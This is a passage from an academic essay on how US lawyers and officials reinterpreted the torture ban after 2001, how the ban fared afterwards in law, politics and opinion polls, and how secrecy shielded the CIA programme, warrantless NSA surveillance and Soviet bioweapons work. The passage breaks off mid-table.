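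A country can keep a defence in its criminal law and still be in breach of its treaty, but the lawyers denied that there would be a breach. In a letter to Gonzales on the same day, the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) wrote that interrogators who complied with the statute could not violate the Convention. Yoo, who signed the letter, reasoned that the United States had ratified the Convention with an understanding that defined torture in the words the statute later used. He treated this understanding as a reservation, which can change a state's obligations under treaty law. By this reasoning, whatever the lawyers excluded from the statute was also excluded from the Convention, at least for the United States.

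Yoo wrote that no state appeared to have objected to the American definition of torture, and that only Germany had commented on the American conditions. He missed at least one objection, which the Netherlands made in 1996 and which is in the United Nations treaty record. It says that the American understanding appears to restrict the Convention's definition and has no effect on American obligations. Yoo also pointed out, correctly, that no international court could review the matter, because the United States had refused the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. That made the United States less likely to be held to account but did not change what the law required.

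### Ten techniques

None of this approved any particular method. A second memo of 1 August 2002 did. Bybee (2002), in *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative*, advised the CIA on its plans for Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner whom the agency then believed to be among al Qaeda's most senior members. The CIA proposed ten techniques:

- grasping him by the collar
- "walling", which means pushing him against a flexible false wall
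- holding his face still
- slapping his face
- shutting him in a cramped box
- putting an insect in the box
- making him stand leaning on his fingers against a wall
- putting him in stress positions
- keeping him awake for up to eleven days
- waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water onto a cloth over a bound prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning

Bybee found that none of the interrogation techniques was torture. In the part of his reasoning printed by the Las Vegas Weekly, he wrote that muscle fatigue was not severe pain and was not even difficult to endure. Interrogators would slap with their fingers slightly spread, which he said hurt less than a closed hand. He also said the false wall would make a loud noise, so the prisoner would think the impact was worse than it was.

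Waterboarding was harder to justify, because Bybee accepted that it amounted to a threat of imminent death, one of the four causes of mental suffering listed in the statute. But the statute also requires prolonged mental harm, and he concluded that waterboarding would cause none. He relied largely on the experience of American servicemen waterboarded in survival training. Unlike Abu Zubaydah, those men had good reason to trust that their instructors would not drown them, and they knew the exercise would end.

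The law professor Dale Carpenter gave Bybee more credit than most critics did. He accepted that a US lawyer in 2002 might sometimes resolve real doubts about a borderline method in the interrogators' favour. But he did not see how waterboarding or eleven days without sleep could be borderline, and he noted that Bybee had not considered how interrogators would keep a man awake for that long.

The advice also depended on information from the CIA. The agency had told Bybee that any repetition of the techniques would not be substantial, but according to its inspector general, interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that August.

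On 14 March 2003, Yoo (2003) extended the same reasoning to the armed forces in *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States*, a memo to William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel. Yoo repeated passages on intent from the August memo almost word for word, but he went further on international law. He wrote that the president could suspend any treaty, and that an order to use methods inconsistent with the Convention would itself amount to suspending it. On this theory a president could never breach the Convention, because ordering the breach would remove the duty. The Convention requires a state that wants to leave to give written notice, and the state stays bound for another year. The other parties would not have known about a suspension made by secret order.

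The Senate Armed Services Committee investigated the military's treatment of prisoners and, in its 2008 report, rejected the explanation that a few soldiers had misbehaved on their own. The committee said senior officials had asked how to use aggressive techniques and "redefined the law to create the appearance of legality" (quoted in Birdsall).

### Avoiding the ban on cruel treatment

The lawyers had conceded in August 2002 that a method might be cruel, inhuman or degrading without being torture. Article 16 of the Convention also forbids such treatment, so narrowing the definition of torture was not enough. For some time they could set the problem aside, because the criminal statute covers only torture and nobody would go to prison for breaching article 16. They later answered it with two arguments.

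The first was the American reservation that ties article 16 to three amendments to the US Constitution. In its August memo, the Justice Department traced the reservation to the Reagan administration's worry about a European case in which a German prison had refused to recognize a prisoner's sex change. American officials did not want a vague phrase like "degrading treatment" to prohibit more than the Constitution did. In the 2000s, government lawyers argued that foreign prisoners held abroad have no rights under those amendments, and that the reservation therefore left them unprotected by article 16.

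The lawyers' other argument was that Article 16 did not cover the CIA's prisoners. The article obliges a state to prevent cruel treatment in "any territory under its jurisdiction", and the CIA was holding the prisoners in secret sites in other countries.

The treaty's text gives the territorial argument some support, but the argument from the reservation is much weaker. Sofaer, who had presented the treaty to the Senate, objected in 2005 that the reservation concerned what the words meant, not where they applied. Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam, told the Senate that year that America was now the only country claiming a legal right to treat people cruelly.

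A May 2005 memo added a third argument in case the first two failed. The constitutional test for official cruelty is whether conduct "shocks the conscience". Bradbury (2005), who then ran the OLC, admitted that he could not state a precise test because the Supreme Court had declined to give one, but he still concluded that the CIA's techniques did not shock the conscience.

### The retreat

By then the OLC had already withdrawn the August 2002 memo. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who took over the office in October 2003, thought the opinions were badly reasoned. That December he told the Defense Department to stop relying on Yoo's March 2003 memo, and in June 2004, after the August 2002 memo leaked, he withdrew it too. He did not withdraw the companion memo approving the ten techniques.

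The replacement, the Justice Department's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), came out on 30 December 2004. Daniel Levin, who wrote it after Goldsmith left, rejected the comparison with organ failure and the phrase "excruciating and agonizing". He also recognized severe physical suffering as distinct from severe physical pain, which matters for methods that exhaust people without injuring them. He dropped the sections on presidential power and criminal defences as "unnecessary", because the president had ordered that nobody commit torture, but he did not call them wrong. In a footnote he wrote that the office had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change, so the CIA could carry on as before. In May 2005 Bradbury approved the CIA's techniques again under the new standard, including waterboarding,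 both singly and in combination.

Congress closed the territorial gap that December. McCain's amendment, which became the Detainee Treatment Act, banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, whatever their nationality or location. The Senate had backed it 90 to 9. The Act also restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual, but only for prisoners held by the Defense Department. The CIA could still use other methods if they did not shock the conscience. When Bush signed the Act, he said he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief, reviving the presidential-power argument that Levin had removed from the memo a year earlier.

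In February 2006 Philip Zelikow, counsellor to the secretary of state, circulated a dissent. He had found no precedent in the Second World War, Korea or Vietnam for authorizing such methods, and thought several of them, alone or together, breached article 16. Birdsall reports that the White House tried to collect and destroy every copy. One survived and became public in 2012.

The lawyers' next setback came in June 2006, when the Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3 did apply to the conflict with al Qaeda, undoing the determination of February 2002. The Court read "not of an international character" to mean any conflict that is not between nations, so the two meanings of "international" no longer left a gap in the article's coverage. Interrogators now faced possible prosecution under the War Crimes Act. Within four months Congress passed the Military Commissions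 Act, which shortened the list of breaches that counted as crimes and gave the president authority to interpret the rest.

Bush used that authority in an executive order in July 2007, and Bradbury approved a shorter list of six techniques that no longer included waterboarding. Bradbury defended the six by weighing the prisoner's treatment against the government's interest in preventing attacks. Birdsall sees this as a change from denying that the conduct was torture to admitting that it was cruel and calling it necessary. It was still redefinition, because under such a test the same act becomes less cruel in law as the threat grows.

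On 15 January 2009, five days before the administration ended, Bradbury disowned some of the office's broader claims about presidential power and said that lawyers had written them under great pressure after the attacks. On 22 January President Barack Obama revoked the 2007 order. He made Common Article 3 the minimum standard, applied the Army Field Manual to every agency, including the CIA, and told officials not to rely on the previous administration's interrogation opinions.

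By then the CIA had held at least 119 people, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the programme, whose summary came out in December 2014. The committee found that interrogators had used the techniques on at least 39 of them, and on 17 of those without approval from headquarters. It judged that at least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention.

The CIA replied in detail. It accepted that it had managed the programme badly at the start, but disputed the committee's findings that the techniques had produced no unique intelligence and that the agency had systematically misled the White House, Congress and the public. It also objected that the committee's staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The committee replied that a criminal investigation had made interviews impossible, so it had used transcripts of earlier ones. Most of this dispute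 is about what the programme achieved and what the CIA told others about it, so the numbers would change little even if the agency were right on both points.

### What the effort to appear lawful means

Birdsall thinks the memos show that the ban still influenced the government, because officials went to great trouble to claim they were complying with international law when they could have ignored it. Their critics in Congress based their arguments on the same treaties. In 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that customary law does not require pain as severe as that of organ failure for an act to count as torture, whatever the American executive had decided, and that a country's power does not turn its practice into law. On this reading, the dispute left the ban clearer than before.

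This is partly right, because the opinions were written arguments that other people could later read and criticize. The list of permitted techniques did get shorter, and the territorial reading did not last. But the pressure that shortened the list came from Congress, the Supreme Court and the press. When the OLC itself revised its definition of torture in December 2004, it still permitted the same methods, so the legal test did little to constrain anyone.

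A simpler explanation is that officials wanted the opinions because CIA officers feared prosecution. On Koh's scale this is compliance rather than obedience, and it would explain why so much of the August memo is about defences. The opinions protected the officers well, and in 2009 Obama said that the government would not prosecute those who had relied on them in good faith. A Justice Department review concluded that Yoo had shown "poor judgment" and that his memos were one-sided, but, as Truthout's *The Torture Memo John Yoo Should Have Written* complains, it did not refer him for discipline.

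So the second reading, that lawyers can strip a norm of its content while everyone still professes it, better describes the years from 2002 to 2005, when most of the interrogations took place. It also suggests that some respect for the law may have made the programme easier to run, because an officer who would have refused an order to torture could accept an order to use a technique that the OLC had cleared.

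## What happened to the torture ban afterwards

Obama's order of January 2009 ended the CIA's interrogation programme, but by then the ban had been under attack for seven years. Schmidt and Sikkink looked for damage to the ban abroad by comparing its robustness before and after the American challenge. Their findings differed across the four dimensions of robustness they examined.

### Other governments

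Belief in the ban's legitimacy held up. More than forty countries joined the Convention against Torture between 2000 and 2017, and no state withdrew from it or from the two regional treaties against torture. Ten of the new members declined to recognize the competence of the Committee against Torture, a higher proportion than among earlier members. Four rejected the Convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, and the conditions the United States attached in 1994 may have helped them justify this. Governments had seldom objected to such conditions before 2000, but twenty-six now did so formally. Qatar withdrew its reservations, perhaps as a result.

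The leaked cables show that American allies complained early, but mostly in private and to little effect. Dutch officials raised Guantánamo Bay, the US base in Cuba where the military held prisoners, in every bilateral discussion of human rights between August 2002 and August 2003. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The European Union made no public statement on the secret prisons until December 2006, three months after Bush admitted they existed.

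A few governments did more than complain. Dutch ministers worried that people captured by their soldiers might end up in Guantánamo, which delayed a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Others used the American example to answer criticism of their own conduct. In 2006, when an American official challenged the speaker of Gambia's National Assembly over detention and torture after an alleged coup attempt, the speaker compared Gambia's policies with Guantánamo. No government praised torture or declared that the ban no longer applied.

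Forty states had actively helped the CIA by assisting in kidnappings, hosting a secret prison or torturing a prisoner on its behalf. The most worrying result is that their average torture scores, which were statistically indistinguishable from those of other states before 2001, got worse relative to them afterwards. This did not happen in the democracies among the forty, which suggests that the harm was concentrated where officials had little reason to fear a court.

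The jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 probably does not just reflect closer scrutiny of the helpers after European inquiries exposed them, since Romania was the only European country behind it. The others included Algeria, Yemen and Jordan. A harder problem is that the CIA did not choose its partners at random. Governments fighting their own armed opponents had more reason to cooperate, and also more reason to torture after 2001 whatever Washington did. Ethiopia and Kenya began using rendition (the secret transfer of prisoners between countries) and secret detention after working with the CIA, which fits the "green light" explanation, but they were also reacting to the fall of Mogadishu. The result is good evidence that helping the CIA was associated with later abuse, but weaker evidence that it caused the abuse.

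The institutions that implement the ban kept growing. The number of states with standing invitations to United Nations human rights investigators rose from two in 1999 to 117 by 2017. Issuing an invitation is easy for a government, so the court cases matter more. In 2009 an Italian court convicted twenty-three Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping an Egyptian in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he was tortured. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport amounted to torture and that Macedonia was responsible for its part. The Court later ruled against Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Italy.

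Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that governments resisted more because they expected enforcement than because of the law on paper. The two scholars hoped that an International Criminal Court investigation in Afghanistan would strengthen that expectation. The Court's judges authorized one in 2020, but the following year the prosecutor set aside the allegations against Americans to focus on the Taliban and Islamic State. In June 2025 the United States sanctioned two of the judges who had authorized the investigation.

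### Whether rulings made the ban clearer

International bodies can also respond to a breach by stating more exactly what the rule forbids. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that much of the modern definition of torture developed this way. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, four European governments filed complaints about torture there. The European Commission of Human Rights had no definition to apply, so it described torture as a generally aggravated form of inhuman treatment, inflicted for a purpose such as getting information. In 1976 the Commission found that Britain's five interrogation techniques in Northern Ireland met that definition. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights disagreed and reserved the word for treatment that deserved a "special stigma".

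The Court's judgment made the ban less clear for decades. Britain, with American support, tried and failed to write the higher threshold into the Convention against Torture, whose drafters left out the word "aggravated". But an Israeli commission relied on the judgment in 1987 to defend "moderate physical pressure", and the US Justice Department used it in 2002. Britain returned to the five techniques in the early 2000s.

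The Committee against Torture rejected that reading. In 1997 it told Israel that its methods were torture, particularly in combination. In 2006 it told the United States to rescind waterboarding and other methods. Its second General Comment, which it drafted with both disputes in mind and adopted in 2008, answered the American arguments fairly directly:

- The duty to prevent ill-treatment largely coincides with the duty to prevent torture, and a state may not suspend either.
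- The Convention applies wherever a state has control in fact, which includes secret prisons abroad.
- The threat of terrorism does not create an exception.

So the ban became clearer, and Lesch argues persuasively that the wording would be different without these cases. It is less certain that the clearer wording restrained anyone. The General Comment is not binding, the US State Department published a detailed critique denying it legal effect, and it appeared after the CIA had stopped using the harshest methods. In 2014 American officials returned to the Committee, accepted that the "enhanced" techniques had been torture and said the government had ended them. Lesch sees this as an attempt to shed the label of deviant, and it probably was, though Obama had ended the programme five years earlier.

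### The ban in American law and politics

A later president could have revoked Obama's order, but in November 2015 Congress put the order's main rule into law as section 1045 of that year's defence authorization act. The section began as an amendment by Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein, which the Senate passed by 78 votes to 21. It allows interrogators to use only the methods in the Army Field Manual on anyone the United States holds in an armed conflict, whichever agency holds them. This closed the gap that the Detainee Treatment Act had left for the CIA. The section also requires the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to prisoners. The Defense Department still writes the manual and can change the list of methods, but the manual must stay public.

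Congress took no comparable action on past abuses. Christopher Kutz (2014) pointed out in *How Norms Die: Torture and Assassination in American Security Policy* that the only CIA or military personnel who had been criminally punished were a few low-ranking soldiers from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq whose photographs caused a scandal in 2004. A Justice Department inquiry into the deaths of two prisoners had ended in 2012 without charges. No American court has since convicted anyone for using a technique that the OLC had approved.

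In the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding". Bush's officials had always denied that they tortured, but Trump openly attacked the ban's validity. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, this new kind of challenge should have been more dangerous to the ban. After he won, his administration drafted an order to return to the Bush-era policies, and in 2018 he made Gina Haspel, who had overseen torture at a secret prison, director of the CIA. But the Bush-era methods did not return. Schmidt and Sikkink give much of the credit to resistance from the military and from officials such as the defence secretary, James Mattis.

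There is no public sign that the second Trump administration revived the methods in 2025 or 2026, or that Congress weakened the 2015 statute. This is only modest reassurance, because the CIA had used its techniques for nearly two years before the August 2002 memo leaked. No attack on the scale of September 11 has yet tested the statute.

### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters have asked Americans about torture in very different words. Pew Research Center has asked for years whether torture of suspected terrorists to gain important information is often, sometimes, rarely or never justified (*Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture*, 2009). Gallup asked about "harsh interrogation techniques". Just after the Senate committee published its summary, a Washington Post-ABC News poll asked about the CIA's treatment of prisoners (Daily Herald, *Poll: Majority of Americans back 9/11 torture*).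 Reuters/Ipsos asked about torture "against terrorists to obtain information about terrorism", according to The Washington Times (2016).

| Date | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Pew Research Center, repeated question | 43% often or sometimes justified, 53% rarely or never |
| April 2009 | Pew Research Center, repeated question | 49% often or sometimes, 47% rarely or never |
| 2009 | Gallup, harsh techniques | 55% justified, 36% not |
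| August 2011 | Pew Research Center, repeated question | 53% often or sometimes |
| December 2014 | Washington Post-ABC (Daily Herald), CIA methods | 59% in favour, 31% against |
| March 2016 | Reuters/Ipsos (The Washington Times), torture of terrorists | 63% often or sometimes, 15% never |
| October–November 2016 | Pew Research Center, any circumstances | 48% acceptable in some, 49% in none |

The last two rows are only seven months apart, yet the share rejecting torture outright is 15% in one and 49% in the other. Pew offered a choice between some circumstances and none, while Reuters/Ipsos also offered "rarely". The Reuters/Ipsos poll opened on 22 March 2016, the day of the Brussels bombings. Researchers writing in The Conversation warn against counting everyone who will not say "never" as a supporter of torture, because few people are comfortable with moral absolutes. That is a sensible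 way to read public opinion, but the ban is itself absolute, so even answers that allow rare exceptions conflict with it.

On average, polls from 2001 to 2009 found more Americans against torture than for it, despite the common belief that a frightened public demanded it. *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, collected thirty-two polls from those years. An average of 55% of respondents opposed torture and 40.8% favoured it, and a majority in favour did not appear until June 2009, according to International Business Times' *Torture And Public Opinion*. The Monkey Cage's *A False Consensus about Public Opinion on Torture* (2010) adds that majorities opposed most of the specific methods even when the question did not call them torture. It suggests that politicians and journalists mistook their own view for the majority's.

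Support for torture then rose slowly and divided along party lines. In YouGov's *Most Americans think torture can be justified*, a poll taken after the Senate summary, 38% of Democrats but only 11% of Republicans said torture was never justified. Researchers writing in The Conversation think people were adjusting their views to match their party's leaders. Nylen and Carpenter (2019), in *Questions of life and death*, suggest that the polls themselves may do some harm, because asking when torture is justified invites people to treat it as negotiable.

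### From torture to killing

Kutz's account is about policymakers more than voters. When officials have fully internalized a norm, he argues, the forbidden act never comes up as an option. As the norm decays, they begin to weigh it against other considerations, then treat it as an obstacle, and finally stop mentioning it. He blames the American change on a "utilitarianism of fear", in which officials imagined attacks so catastrophic that even a small chance of preventing one seemed to outweigh anything they might do to a prisoner. Resistance came mainly from professional interrogators and military lawyers, many of whom thought torture dishonourable, but civilian leaders, who answer to voters, overruled them. Kutz concludes that democracies are good at adopting humane norms but poor at keeping them under threat.

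His other example is assassination. President Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, after a congressional investigation of the CIA. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings of Palestinians, and in a poll that August, 68% of Americans disapproved of them too. By 2014 the United States had carried out roughly 390 drone strikes in Pakistan and more than 1,000 in Afghanistan, and 66% of American voters supported drone strikes abroad.

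Kutz acknowledges that the two cases differ. Officials approved torture in a panic and over objections from parts of the military, but they expanded drone killing calmly and met little resistance. The law on killing was also looser, since the laws of war allow a state to kill enemy fighters. Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, argues that the Reagan administration had already set out to undermine the assassination ban and had largely succeeded. If so, the ban was much weaker in 2001 than Kutz assumes, and the case is less useful evidence of how a settled norm collapses.

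*How Norms Die: A Response* (2014), a reply on the journal's blog, similarly objects that the norm against torture had never been tested, because nobody in Washington thought torture was needed before 2001. On this view, governments observe humanitarian rules towards enemies who may observe them in return and with whom they expect to make peace, and al Qaeda met neither condition. This explains why officials singled out al Qaeda prisoners, but not why many American interrogators objected to mistreating them. Those objections are Kutz's best evidence that the norm had taken hold somewhere.

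In *Till death do us part*, Heaphy and Heaphy make the stronger claim that defending one norm weakened another. Drawing on documents and interviews, they argue that foreign criticism and court rulings made detention and torture burdensome, which gave the Obama administration an incentive to expand drone killing. Killing suspects avoided the need to imprison them and the possibility that they would sue.

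The dates only partly fit the displacement explanation. The first reported drone strike on an al Qaeda suspect was in Yemen in 2002, the same year that the CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah. Strikes became much more frequent in 2008, under Bush. By then the Supreme Court had ruled against him in *Hamdan* and the CIA programme had wound down, so legal pressure may have contributed before Obama took office. But drone technology had also improved, and drones let a president strike without sending troops. Most of the strikes that Kutz counts were in Afghanistan, where the United States was at war and would have used air power anyway. Killing a suspect is also a poor substitute for interrogation if the aim is information. Displacement probably explains some of the strikes away from battlefields, but nobody has shown how many. The practice has since spread beyond terrorism. In September 2025 the US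 military began destroying boats that the government accused of carrying drugs, killing people whom the Coast Guard would normally have arrested.

### How far the ban recovered

Percy and Sandholtz forecast that the torture ban would recover, and they have been largely right about the law. American law on interrogation is stricter than it was in 2001, the Convention has more parties, and the Committee against Torture has rejected the arguments in the memos. McKeown's forecast that the ban would slowly die has been largely wrong internationally, but he was partly right about the United States, where a candidate could campaign on torture and win the presidency. The best supported of the simple verdicts is that the ban recovered in law while public attitudes towards it worsened. However, support for torture rose mostly after the programme had stopped, so that rise can't have caused the programme,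 and it has not so far brought it back.

The lack of prosecutions may matter more than the polls. Officers who receive a doubtful order after another attack will know that nobody went to prison for following the OLC's advice last time. But the 2015 statute leaves government lawyers less room to argue. In 2002 they had to explain why a method was not torture, and could argue over the word "severe", whereas now they would have to explain why a method missing from a published list is on it.

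## How secrecy protects violations

The 2015 statute restrains interrogators partly because the list of permitted methods is public. In 2002 the government kept both the methods and the legal advice secret, which probably did as much to sustain the CIA programme as the arguments in the memos. When officials decide who may know about a practice, they also decide who can review it. Experts who would object hear only part of it or nothing at all. Judges and legislators cannot stop a practice they do not know about, and foreign governments cannot condemn it. Meanwhile the staff get used to the work, so by the time outsiders judge it, stopping means admitting to years of breaches.

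### Choosing the reviewers

The August 2002 memo that redefined torture was not classified, but officials kept it secret by controlling who received a copy. The fullest account is the *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009) by the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility. Early drafts were addressed to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, and the final version to the White House. Rizzo told investigators that an unclassified memo addressed to the CIA would have confirmed that the secret programme existed.

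Only a few people saw the drafts, including Gonzales and the legal adviser to the National Security Council, as well as Michael Chertoff, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division. At a meeting on 13 July 2002, the FBI director's chief of staff said that the bureau would take no part in such interrogations, even if they were legal, or in further discussions. This let the FBI avoid complicity, but the meetings lost an agency with long experience of questioning suspects. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, wanted the attorney general's personal opinion because her staff worried that the OLC was not consulting anyone else.

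In July, the CIA's own specialists had warned the OLC that although survival training did volunteers no measurable harm, they could not promise the same for a prisoner who believed he would be treated this way for the rest of his life. Bybee still relied largely on evidence from the training. Almost nobody outside the group could compare the warning with his conclusion.

Patrick Philbin, another OLC deputy, told Yoo that the sections on presidential power and criminal defences should come out. By Philbin's account, Yoo answered, "They want it in there." Philbin still advised Bybee that he could sign, later explaining that he saw no reason to think anyone would use the memo to justify more than the ten techniques. Seven months after Bybee signed, Yoo put almost all of the memo into his advice to the armed forces.

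The Senate Intelligence Committee's study found that the CIA did not brief the secretary of state, Colin Powell, on the specifics of its interrogation program until September 2003. In an email that July, a CIA officer wrote that the White House feared Powell would "blow his stack" if he found out. Briefing Powell would have revealed nothing to Al Qaeda, so he was excluded only to avoid an argument.

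The Pentagon's case is similar. People who wanted to use the CIA's interrogation techniques heard about the legal advice before people who opposed the techniques. Yoo said that Defense Department staff were not allowed to know about the CIA programme or the August memo, but the ethics investigators found that in October 2002 a CIA lawyer had briefed military interrogators at Guantánamo on the techniques and the legal analysis behind them.

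In December 2002, Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, learned from naval investigators that interrogators at Guantánamo were abusing prisoners. He objected repeatedly. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, a draft memo calling some of the techniques unlawful, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless the techniques stopped. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval the same day, about four weeks after one well-placed objector had learned the facts.

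Rumsfeld then ordered a working group on interrogation, with Mora as a member. Yoo and a colleague gave the group the August memo's legal advice without showing anyone the memo, so Mora was arguing against a document he could not read. The Pentagon completed the group's report that April, but Mora did not learn it was finished until the following year.

### Congress, courts and allies

The CIA first briefed members of Congress on the techniques in September 2002, after it had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah. It told only the chairman and the senior opposition member of each intelligence committee, who could not discuss the matter with colleagues. Nancy Pelosi, one of the four, later said the CIA had told her that it was not using waterboarding, but the agency's records indicate otherwise. The CIA did not brief the rest of the Senate committee until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged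 the secret prisons. By then it had destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations.

The courts knew even less. On 28 April 2004, a government lawyer told the Supreme Court that the American executive did not use even mild torture. Khaled El-Masri, who later won his case in Strasbourg, sued in the United States in 2005. Judges there dismissed his claim because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on security grounds.

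In early 2006, while European governments were asking about the secret prisons, the United States set up a group of officials to travel abroad and defend its treatment of detainees. According to Schmidt and Sikkink, abuse in the prisons continued until late 2007. The officials were therefore defending a policy their audiences could not examine.

### Abu Ghraib and the June 2004 leak

A soldier at Abu Ghraib gave army investigators a disc of photographs in January 2004, and the army dealt with the matter internally. CBS broadcast some of them on 28 April, hours after the Supreme Court had heard the assurance about torture. The pictures showed military guards abusing Iraqi prisoners, often in ways nobody in Washington had approved, so they were not direct evidence about the CIA. But they made official denials much harder to believe, and reporters began looking for the legal advice behind American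 interrogations.

The Washington Post reported on the August memo on 8 June. Within about a week Goldsmith, who had doubted its reasoning but left it in force, withdrew it. On 22 June Gonzales told reporters that parts of the discussion were "irrelevant and unnecessary". The same day the deputy attorney general, James Comey, told reporters anonymously, "We're scrubbing the whole thing."

The leak changed the published law more than the practice. The CIA suspended the techniques that summer, but the OLC soon began approving them again, one prisoner at a time. In December 2004, the OLC posted on its website the replacement memo, which defined torture. Bradbury's memos of May 2005, which set out what that definition allowed, were classified, and the public learned of them only when The New York Times revealed them in October 2007.

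Accountability came even later. The ethics investigators opened their inquiry in October 2004 and had to obtain special clearances before witnesses would talk freely. Most of Yoo's emails had been deleted, as had Philbin's from the weeks when the lawyers finished the memos. Ashcroft, the former attorney general, refused an interview. The investigators finished in July 2009, seven years after the events, and found professional misconduct. David Margolis, a career prosecutor, then softened the finding, which spared Yoo a referral for discipline, according to Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo*.

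### Warrantless surveillance

The same administration ran a second secret programme, which went against a domestic law rather than an international norm. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping in the United States for intelligence purposes. After the September 11 attacks, the White House asked Michael Hayden, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether his agency could do more. He sounded like an official who had internalized the rule when he answered that it could not within its existing authority. Asked what he might do with more authority, he drew up a list. In October 2001, Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications without a warrant.

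The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the Intelligence Community Inspectors General describes how Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about the programme. Until May 2003 Yoo was the only OLC lawyer who knew, and not even his superior, Bybee, was told. Ashcroft certified the programme as lawful on the day he first heard of it. He later asked the White House to brief his deputy and his chief of staff, but it did not approve the request. On the surveillance court, only the presiding judge knew of the programme.

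Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly meant the Act to limit the president's wartime powers. He did not mention a section that allows surveillance without a warrant for fifteen days after Congress declares war. That section strongly suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. He also misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. Other lawyers would normally have reviewed the opinion, and one of them would probably have noticed these errors.

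Renewal of the surveillance programme became routine. About every 45 days, CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, recommending that the surveillance continue. No director refused to sign. Staff who prepared the later assessments called them the "scary memos" and understood that if they found a threat, the programme would probably be renewed.

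Philbin took over from Yoo in 2003 and persuaded the vice president's counsel to give Goldsmith access too. Within months, both doubted that parts of the programme were legal. Comey agreed with them. Ashcroft also agreed in early March 2004, and fell seriously ill the same day. On 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and pointed out that Comey was now the acting attorney general. Bush signed the renewal the next day without the Justice Department's approval.

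Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, all prepared to resign. In his draft letter, Goldsmith complained of the programme's "over-secrecy". Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and changed the programme five days later, stopping the activities they considered unlawful. According to documents that became public in 2013, the main one was the bulk collection of data about emails. The surveillance court allowed a version of it in July 2004.

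This was partly a success for internal review, but the programme had already run for two and a half years, and the public learned nothing of the dispute. The New York Times knew about the wiretapping by then or soon after, but held its story for more than a year at the government's request, until December 2005. The programme moved under court orders in 2007, and in 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international calls and emails than it had used in the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged. Exposure ended the violation largely by leading Congress to change the law to fit the practice.

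In July 2009, the National Security Archive was still suing to obtain the legal opinions, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) released a partly declassified version of its full report in 2015, after The New York Times sued.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

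The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

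In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. The United States publicly doubted the story, but some respected American scientists found it plausible, and nobody could visit the site to check. Western governments had no firm proof of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

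Even then, Britain and the United States did not tell the public. They raised the matter privately with Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to weaken him. The Soviet government let British and American experts visit some laboratories in 1991 but kept equipment and records from them. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Foreign inspectors have never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

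Secrecy also affected what the scientists believed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in late 1991. People feel much less bound by a rule when they think everyone else is secretly breaking it, and secrecy keeps them from learning that they are wrong.

### Deep and shallow secrets

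*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that the government is withholding something but not what it is, and deep when they do not know that it is withholding anything. Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Pozen measures depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out.

Outsiders can act on a shallow secret. By late 2002 newspapers were reporting rough treatment of terrorism suspects, and in October 2003 the American Civil Liberties Union requested the government's records on detainees. Its lawsuit eventually produced more than 100,000 pages. Outsiders could not have made a comparable request about the NSA programme because they did not know it existed.

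On these measures the Soviet programme was the deepest of the three and the CIA's the shallowest.

| Programme | Who could object from inside | What outsiders knew | When they could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Staff with no independent court, legislature or press to turn to | Suspicions, mainly after 1979 | 1992, after about 17 years |
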